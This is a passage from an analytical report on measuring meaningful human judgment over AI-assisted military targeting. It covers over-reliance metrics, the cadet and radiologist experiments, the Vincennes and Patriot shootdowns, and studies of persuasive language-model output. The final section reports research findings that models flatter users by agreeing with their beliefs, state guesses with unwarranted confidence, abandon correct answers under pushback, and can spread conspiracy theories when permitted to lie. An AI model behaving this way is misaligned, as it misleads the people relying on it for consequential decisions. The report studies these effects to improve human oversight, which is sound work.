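The table matches each property with something a tester could record and with the nearest clause in the 2023 Department of Defense directive. These matches are an interpretation. A program could also use the measures for advisory software that the directive doesn't cover.

| Property | What a tester can observe | Directive clause it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | Whether the person can state the main facts in the source reports, including some that the summary left out | 1.2.a.(2)(c), on data sources that personnel can see into and audit |
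| Understanding of the system's limits | Whether the person can predict which kinds of cases the model gets wrong, compared with its known errors | 2.9.b.(8) and 4.1.d.(4), on understanding capabilities and limitations |
| Independent view | The decision and level of confidence that the person records before seeing the advice | None directly; 1.2.a is the closest |
| Time | Accuracy at the real pace of work, compared with accuracy on similar cases without a time limit | 4.1.c.(1), on judgment within the planned process of use |
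| Real power to refuse | Whether a refusal stops the target in an exercise, how quickly, and what happens to the person who refused | 1.2.a, on allowing judgment; 1.2.a.(3)(c), on switching functions off |
| Sensitivity to whether the advice is right | The gap between approval rates for correct and incorrect advice | 4.1.d.(1), on demonstrating that people can exercise judgment; 1.2.b, on appropriate care |

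The first five rows mostly concern opportunity and process. The last row is the closest to outcome and the hardest to fake. To measure it, testers need ground truth, meaning a correct answer for each case that they know and the participants don't. They could adapt Kahn and colleagues' task, in which people identified a target with help from an algorithm or a human analyst.

Asking officers to commit to an answer before they see the model's advice measures their independent view, but it may also make them more careful than they would be at work, where the advice appears immediately. One solution is to ask for a first answer in only half of the cases and compare the two halves. The usual measures of over-reliance also start from these first answers.

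### Signatures, seconds, overrides and trust

All these measures take effort, so program staff will be tempted to use numbers that their software already logs. Those numbers are only useful if they have construct validity, a term from psychological testing that means a measure captures what it is named for. A bathroom scale has poor construct validity as a measure of fitness. Its reading is precise, but it can go up when someone gains muscle and down when they fall ill.

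A signature shows who had authority and whom to hold accountable for a mistake, but almost nothing about whether the signer thought about the decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final word on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. In their view, people shouldn't have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who doesn't engage in the assessment has the authority to decide but may lack the ability to use it.

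The time a person spends on a decision reflects how hard the case is and how experienced the person is, as well as how carefully they considered it. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot can have meaningful control even with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. Wood and Rebera note that a veteran commander can make a sound decision with little effort where a novice would struggle. Recorded time can also include interruptions, such as a phone call the officer takes with the folder open. Time is more useful as a minimum, because someone who approves a ten-page folder in four seconds hasn't read it.

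The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is probably the most tempting measure because a high rate looks like proof that people are thinking. Suppose three units each review 100 nominated targets and reject 30.

| | Wrong targets nominated | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
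| Unit C | 5 | 1 | 29 | 4 |

Unit A is vigilant and caught every mistake. Unit B has a bad model, and the staff might have rejected only the absurd nominations, such as a missile launcher in the middle of a lake, and let through 30 errors that took some reading to find. Unit C's staff distrust a good model. They rejected 29 valid targets and were more likely to reject a valid target (about 31 percent) than an invalid one (20 percent). Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate outputs, so Unit C's pattern is plausible.

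A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If a model makes one mistake in 100 nominations and the staff catch it, their override rate is only 1 percent, but their judgment may be excellent. Commanders who grade staff on the rate would also give them an incentive to raise it by rejecting a few targets at random.

Self-reported trust measures an attitude. An officer can rate their trust in a tool at two out of seven and still approve everything it proposes, perhaps because each refusal requires a written justification. High trust in a very reliable tool isn't a failure of judgment. Self-reports could help testers explain a result, for example if officers say they noticed a problem but felt unable to refuse. Testers still need a record of what officers did when the tool's advice was right and when it was wrong.

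### Can a test capture moral and legal judgment?

Wood and Rebera would object to much of this. They argue that good judgment means seeing what matters in a particular situation, and that nobody can fully reduce this ability to rules or numbers. One of their examples is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a soldier comes upon bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The enemy may be a lawful target, yet many soldiers hesitate. A scoring key that contains only "valid target" and "invalid target" cannot record this hesitation, and might count it as an error.

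A test score can't certify wisdom or prove that someone exercised judgment, but it can show that judgment is absent. Someone who is exercising judgment over targets should notice at least some plain mistakes, such as a folder whose photographs show a different building from the one at the listed coordinates. If officers approve such folders as often as correct ones, their approval isn't working as judgment, whatever they may be thinking. If they catch the mistakes, they may have good moral judgment, or they may only be good at checking for errors.

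An officer who misses an error may still have exercised judgment, because the error may have been too hard to find, as it arguably was for Ramos. Testers can first check that similar officers find the error when given the source reports and enough time. They can also include cases like the naked soldier without scoring the decision. They could state in a source report that the soldier is naked, leave this out of the model's summary, and ask afterward whether the officer knew it.

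Wood and Rebera's own advice also depends on some kind of assessment, because they recommend that superiors keep opaque systems away from commanders who lack the character and judgment to use them. The evidence for that decision might come from years of observation, but a record of how a commander has handled misleading advice seems like a reasonable addition.

Under Davidovic's minimum standard, human judgment must be a key part of the explanation of an outcome. Agents built on language models can decide which sensors to consult, which reports to trust and when to ask a person for input. Those choices may explain better than the final approval why one truck was hit and not another. Davidovic concludes that human judgment over such agents' work is ineffectual when they combine data for lethal decisions.

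Testers could partly check that conclusion by planting errors upstream, such as giving the agent a false report or making it discard a true one, and seeing whether anyone catches them before approval. If hardly anyone does, Davidovic is probably right about that tool. If people catch most of the errors while working at a realistic pace, the claim is too strong for that use.

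## How is over-reliance on automated advice measured, and how common is it?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have given people faulty automated advice to see how many notice, first in flight simulators and later in hospitals and online surveys. In a standard version of the experiment, the participant answers a question alone, sees a recommendation, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and decides, usually at random, whether the recommendation is right.

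Suppose an analyst has to say whether a vehicle in an image is a missile launcher or a bus. There are four combinations of first answer and advice, but only the two in which they differ can show whether the analyst relies on the advice.

| First answer | Advice | What the final answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Little, because the analyst already agreed |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance, if the analyst switches |
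| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance, if the analyst doesn't switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little, because the analyst already agreed |

The two rates follow from the middle rows:

- Over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice
- Under-reliance rate = refusals of right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

If an analyst starts with the right answer but gets wrong advice in 40 cases, and switches to the advised answer in 10 of them, the over-reliance rate is 25 percent. If the same analyst starts with the wrong answer but gets right advice in 20 other cases, and keeps the wrong answer in 12 of them, the under-reliance rate is 60 percent. One person can have high rates of both. Neither rate counts cases where the analyst's first answer matched the advice. Including those cases in the denominator lowers both rates, even though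 the analyst's behavior hasn't changed.

The three-step experiment measures errors of commission. It can't easily measure errors of omission, because when the machine raises no alert, there is no advice to accept or refuse. Suppose a model scans 300 reports and doesn't flag the one that says a warehouse is now a school. To find out whether the model made analysts less likely to notice that report, testers need to know how often analysts notice it when they review the same 300 reports without the model.

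### Sensitivity and threshold

People may accept wrong advice because they can't tell it from right advice, or because they can tell but are reluctant to object. An over-reliance rate doesn't show which explanation applies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates the two.

Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects, and F the share of right recommendations that the same person rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. Then:

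- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong advice from right. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before objecting, so a higher number means more reluctance to object. The officers below are invented.

| | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
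| Officer B | 50% | 2% | about 2 | about 1 |
| Officer C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Officers B and C both accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but for different reasons. B can tell wrong recommendations from right ones as well as A can, but objects only when nearly certain. A commander could fix this by making it easier to object. C is guessing, so encouraging C to object more often would only make C reject more good and bad targets alike. C needs better evidence or more training.

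Whether A's threshold is better than B's depends on how much harm comes from striking a wrong target and how much from delaying a valid one, and no formula settles how to weigh the two. If 10 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, A would reject about 8 of them along with 158 valid ones, while B would reject 5 wrong targets and about 20 valid ones.

### Cadets, aircraft and an unreliable adviser

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a mandatory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

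Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible to check the answer against a guide. The five harder rounds hid one of the three features completely.

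After each first answer, most participants saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants were told that their team couldn't reach them, and they couldn't revise their answers.

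In easy rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent. These rates are about twice as high mainly because they use a different denominator, not because of the adjustment.

| | Cadets | Public |
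|---|---|---|
| Trials in the first calculation | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same switches, if half of the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted rate, from wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper describes the first calculation as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the paper's total of 516. The first pair of percentages therefore seems to include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. The adjusted pair comes from 870 trials, cadets and public together, in which the advice was wrong. Halving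 the first denominator nearly reproduces the adjusted percentages.

Neither pair of figures is exactly the over-reliance rate, because some participants who got wrong advice had already chosen the same wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets averaged 77 percent correct and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate, the over-reliance rates would be roughly 10 percent for cadets and 35 percent for the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups may be wider than the published figures show.

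It suggests another explanation for the gap. In a choice between two answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and someone guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive testing. Practice scores didn't significantly predict errors in Kahn and colleagues' regression, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the regression doesn't separate people who started with the right answer from those who didn't.

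More seriously, the figures for algorithm aversion appear to count agreement with the advice as aversion to it, so they shouldn't be used as under-reliance rates. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 percent of cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 trials with correct advice, or 89 percent. In most of those 229 trials, they probably weren't rejecting the advice. At their practice accuracy, their first answer would already have matched it in about 200, which leaves about 30 in which a cadet stuck with a wrong answer. The true number could well be higher, because time pressure would have made first answers worse.

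Kahn and colleagues also interpret the cadets' response to the adviser's description as good calibration. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested system makes sense outside the laboratory, but the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets' response to the description therefore does not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

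The study is still useful, because experiments on military samples are rare and the difference in commission errors is large. But it has limits that matter for targeting:

- Cadets aren't experienced analysts or commanders, and these were volunteers.
- Matching a wing to a picture is much simpler than judging whether a compound is a command post.
- The design couldn't detect errors of omission.
- The public took the test three years before the cadets did, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT came out.

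The paper attributes the cadets' better results to West Point's training but acknowledges that it can't prove this. In the regression, knowing more about AI didn't predict fewer errors, so classes about AI may not be the reason. The cadets might instead have tried harder than people filling in an online survey.

### When switching is the only measure

The public sample came from a larger survey in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the same aircraft test to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. In their best-known result, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know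 a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Their main measure, however, counts any switch, whether or not the advice was right. A group that switches more might be more gullible or better at recognizing its own mistakes. The curve therefore shows who was most responsive to advice, and calling its peak automation bias assumes that the extra switching was unwarranted.

An appendix comes closer to answering that question. Among people who had done badly in practice, it compares helpful switches, from a wrong answer to right advice, with harmful switches, from a right answer to wrong advice. The share of switches that were helpful rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. This supports the idea that people with more background are better at choosing when to follow advice. However, few respondents were at the top of the scale, and only 25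 of 9,016 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly.

Participants also switched more in the harder rounds. Bias under pressure may explain part of this, but those rounds hid a feature people needed to identify the aircraft, so relying on someone else's answer was reasonable.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who did not. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the aid. Those who had only the instruments did better than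 those who also had the aid.

Comparing students who had a computer with students who didn't gives stronger evidence of harm than a switching rate, because it shows how people perform without the aid. It also covers cases where the computer gives no warning. The students without a computer knew that nobody else was watching the gauges. Those with one could reasonably expect it to warn them of problems, and when it didn't, some missed problems that the instruments showed plainly.

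Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers built opportunities for both omission and commission errors into scenarios that pilots flew in a cockpit with computer displays. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were prone to remember warning signs that had never appeared but would have explained their actions. This is a problem for testing judgment through later interviews, since an officer may sincerely recall having checked a report that was never on the screen.

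The most striking figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

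These figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, not first and final answers, so they aren't over-reliance rates either. The mammograms with wrong suggestions might also have included some harder cases. Even so, an effect this large in trained specialists makes it hard to be reassured by the cadets' 8 percent. The radiologists had seen the system get ten cases right in a row and had no wing chart to check its next suggestion against. In both respects, their task seems closer than the cadets' to working with a good targeting tool.

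*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 percent of cases, this led to unnecessary drug treatment. The rate of automation bias depends on how hard the advice is to check, how often it has been right before, and who is checking, so there is no general rate that a program manager could apply to Maven.

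### What raises or lowers the rate

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. People who have seen a system work hundreds of times stop checking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

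More accurate software can still be worth having. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in every 100 summaries and staff catch 9 of them, so one gets through. If an improved version makes only 2 mistakes but staff now catch half, one still gets through, and the outcome is neither better nor worse. If staff still caught 9 in 10, only one mistake would get through in every 500 summaries. A test on the old version would not predict these results, because people's vigilance changes along with the software.

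Time pressure and workload are often blamed for over-reliance, and Horowitz and Kahn treat their influence as well established. A person with seven seconds per image has little choice but to rely on something. But workload alone can't explain the bias, because the prescribing study also describes people who opened the information that would have exposed the error and still made it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". In a targeting test, a log showing that an analyst opened the source report is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the analyst took in what it said.

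Experience reduced the effect among Dratsch's radiologists but didn't eliminate it. But in an older study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had seen the automation work so many times.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reports that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in one set of flight simulations. But in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the experiment had held them accountable. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case requiring officers to sign a target folder would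 not make careless ones more careful.

*Check the box!* describes a simulator experiment in which two-person crews were as susceptible to automation bias as individuals. Participants who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify automated advice did better than the control group. However, the prescribing study concludes that interventions, including training about the bias, exposure to automation failures and prompts to verify, have had little success so far. Its conclusion draws on several experiments, so it probably deserves more weight than one encouraging result from a simulator.

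### Do people and AI do better together?

Over-reliance matters less if a person and an AI together still make better decisions than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The analysis covered 106 experiments and 370 effects, according to MIT Sloan, their business school.

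That is a demanding standard. If officers alone get 70 percent of cases right, a model alone gets 90 percent, and officers with the model get 85 percent, the team does better than the officers alone but still counts as a loss in this comparison because it does worse than the model. The result would please a commander who only wants to know whether the software helps, but it also means the officers overturned more of the model's right answers than its wrong ones.

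Combinations of people and AI did better when people alone outperformed the AI alone, and in tasks that involve creating something. Target validation mostly involves making decisions, and models have improved greatly since these experiments. If the model is already more accurate than the human reviewer, the average result is a reason to doubt that human review will add accuracy.

Some combinations of people and AI do better than the average. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors that partly canceled out. But these groups pooled separate diagnoses. If a doctor is instead asked to approve an AI's diagnosis and sees it before forming their own, they may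 repeat its error. This is a good reason to record an officer's own view before the officer sees the AI's, in operations as well as in tests.

### Two shootdowns

Writers on military AI often cite two disasters together to show that people can trust machines too little or too much. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. Both cases support this lesson less clearly than the usual summaries suggest.

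Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the Vincennes overruled the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly identified a civilian airliner. But in an endorsement attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The system collected accurate data, and people had to interpret them.

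The crew's first mistake was to trust a machine signal too much. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, an operator picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the signal came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and that the operator attributed it to the airliner taking off. Aegis had detected the airliner's civilian code. A sailor checked the flight schedule in a dark room, had to account for a time-zone difference, and missed the flight, which was late. The crew entered the contact as an F-14, so the computer displayed their mistaken identification.

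A crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, though that person's own console would have shown it climbing. The investigation's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives information that doesn't fit it. A senior officer passed the reports to the captain without looking at the console directly in front of them, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because trusted colleagues had reported the descent. The captain had less than a minute to decide. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman doubted that it was decisive.

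The crew of the Vincennes ignored accurate data because they believed each other. Nobody appears to have weighed a correct recommendation from Aegis and rejected it, so this is closer to over-reliance on human advice than to algorithm aversion. A test that varied only the software's output would miss this error.

The Patriot case is a better example of people accepting a machine's output. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says that the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to act. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defense. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

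*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, explicitly blames automation bias for this shootdown and that of a US Navy F/A-18. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that phase of the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure as largely automatic and poorly suited to the conditions. Patriot crews faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, a proportion that crews who had learned to expect missiles could not easily have guessed.

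But more skeptical operators might not have saved the Tornado. British investigators found that its transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had no codes loaded for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. In signal detection terms, training had raised the operators' threshold for objecting, while the missing codes and data links had reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell when the system was wrong. Telling them to exercise more judgment would have addressed only the threshold, because they would still have lacked the same information.

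Hawley traces both problems to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix this, and operators' training didn't cover it.

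## What do fluent and persuasive outputs add to the problem?

When the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile, it gave no reasons, so the crew could only believe it or look for other evidence. A language model with the same data could have written a paragraph supporting the classification, citing the aircraft's descent and silent transponder. If an operator had asked whether the aircraft might be a friendly jet, the model could have answered that too, and every fact in both answers could have been true even though the classification was wrong.

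Most experiments on automation bias used an alarm, a label or a recommendation a few words long. A language model gives reasons with its advice and selects the supporting evidence. Users can object and get a reply. The model's answers depend partly on what the user has already typed, and a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Palantir advertises some of this as a benefit. According to Wood and colleagues, users of its MetaConstellation platform can question the system in plain English to clarify its outputs.

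It seems plausible that fluent and persuasive outputs make automation bias worse, but none of the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* directly tested whether fluent language does. The available evidence covers parts of the problem, mostly in medicine and politics, and some of it is reassuring.

### Fluency and confidence

An analyst will probably check a clumsy, hesitant report, but language models give few such cues. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam question. Models guess because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Human preferences also contribute. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found models rarely express uncertainty even when wrong, and traced this to training data in which human raters usually rejected uncertain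 answers.

Suppose one source saw rocket motors in a warehouse and another heard about them from a cousin. A model might summarize either report as "the warehouse stores rocket motors," which gives the analyst no reason to open one report before the other.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, comes closest to military use. People rated 240 model outputs, some from naval scenarios such as deciding whether to engage an adversary's ship or withdraw. On five-point scales, the outputs averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for how readily someone could act on them, but only 2.4 for how clearly they showed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters often disagreed with each other, and the study didn't measure whether anyone would have acted on a wrong answer.

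### Selective evidence

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a library holds 12 reports on a compound. Four mention armed men, and eight describe children arriving every morning. If the summary mentions only the four reports of armed men and links to each, an analyst can check every link, find no mistake, and still misjudge who is at the compound.

The largest persuasion study suggests that model output is convincing because of the facts it contains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes on average to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

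Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than those told to use storytelling or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

The extra claims were less reliable. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When they told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of generating so many claims.

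The participants were members of the public discussing political opinions, which mostly have no correct answer, with models instructed to persuade them. Analysts have source reports and a professional duty to doubt, so the percentages are weak evidence about military staff. But the tendency to treat many supporting facts as a strong case could well carry over. A target folder is largely a collection of supporting facts, and GPT-4o, when told to use information, produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The Army's goal implies 72 seconds per decision, which is too little time for anyone to check 25 claims.

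*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage when language models try to persuade people. Models with permission to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than did those who heard the case against. A later correction reversed the effect, but in targeting a correction may come after the strike.

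### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, at the expense of the truth. An analyst who asks "what suggests this is a command post?" may get a list of everything that does. The model may also go along with a superior's belief, if someone on a military staff types that the colonel thinks the site is a command post.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Let p(h | d₀) be the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis h after seeing some initial evidence d₀. The person picks a hypothesis, and the model supplies an example d₁ that fits it. Averaged over the hypotheses people might pick and the examples they might get:

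E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

People as a group get no closer to the truth, but each person sees one confirming example after another and grows more certain of the hypothesis they happened to pick.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though many people guess that the numbers go up by two. GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. With the chatbot's default behavior, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when it showed random sequences of even numbers. The default behavior also raised people's confidence. More people dropped out of the group shown random sequences, which may have inflated its success rate somewhat.

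A larger experiment found the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The conversations narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but still left people no further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

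The two results may differ because of who controlled the evidence. In the number game, people could learn only from the examples the model picked. In the other experiment, the task description gave them something to reason from, and even a flattering reply contained facts they hadn't considered. If so, sycophancy is more dangerous for an analyst who relies on a model to search the report library than for one who already knows the site and wants a second opinion.

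Disputing a model's answer is a poor way to check it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Casually assertive objections had a persuasion rate of 84.5 percent and led models to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. An officer therefore learns very little about the target when a model backs down after such an objection.

User ratings aren't a much better way to choose a model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so people don't always want more flattery. A program office that picks a model by satisfaction survey could end up with either a sycophantic model or an objective one.

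### Physicians who received wrong advice

Physicians are probably the best available stand-in for intelligence staff, because they too make consequential judgments from incomplete evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for half of the physicians and no errors for the rest.

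The group with errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three error-free cases, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points.

The first group had correct advice on every case, so part of that gap may be help that the second group missed. The trial didn't test physicians without a model, so it can't show whether those with a partly wrong model did worse than they would have done alone. All the physicians were trained, and the training may have reduced the effect. It didn't remove it, so a policy that relies on certified training may not prevent it either.

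Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come much closer to measuring the over-reliance rate. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a model's answer and links to its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer, an over-reliance rate of 35 percent. The under-reliance rate was 36 percent.

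The averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have a source behind them and answers that didn't:

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the model was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Failed to adopt the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

The numbers in the top row are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomize the sources. Physicians who already found the model convincing may have been more likely to see support in a citation, and some questions may have been more confusing than others. Still, these physicians looked at the evidence before they abandoned the right answer.

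Explanations can also fail to protect people from a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of those recommendations did not eliminate the harm. In another study it summarizes, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though some of the explanations contained significant errors. Visible reasoning does give people a basis for rejecting an answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who rejected a model's reasoning ranked its final answer first in only 1 of 50 cases, compared with 153 of 265 when they preferred the reasoning. But they still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones.

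*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In its randomized trial, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the physicians with help evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But they also had the patient in the room, and targeting staff rarely have such direct access to the person they are assessing.

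The direction of these effects probably carries over to trained military staff better than their size does. Several people review targeting decisions, which could help, but an adversary plants false evidence, a problem physicians don't face. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than Chanda's dermatologists did, but the cadets were matching wings to a chart, and the advice came without a supporting argument.

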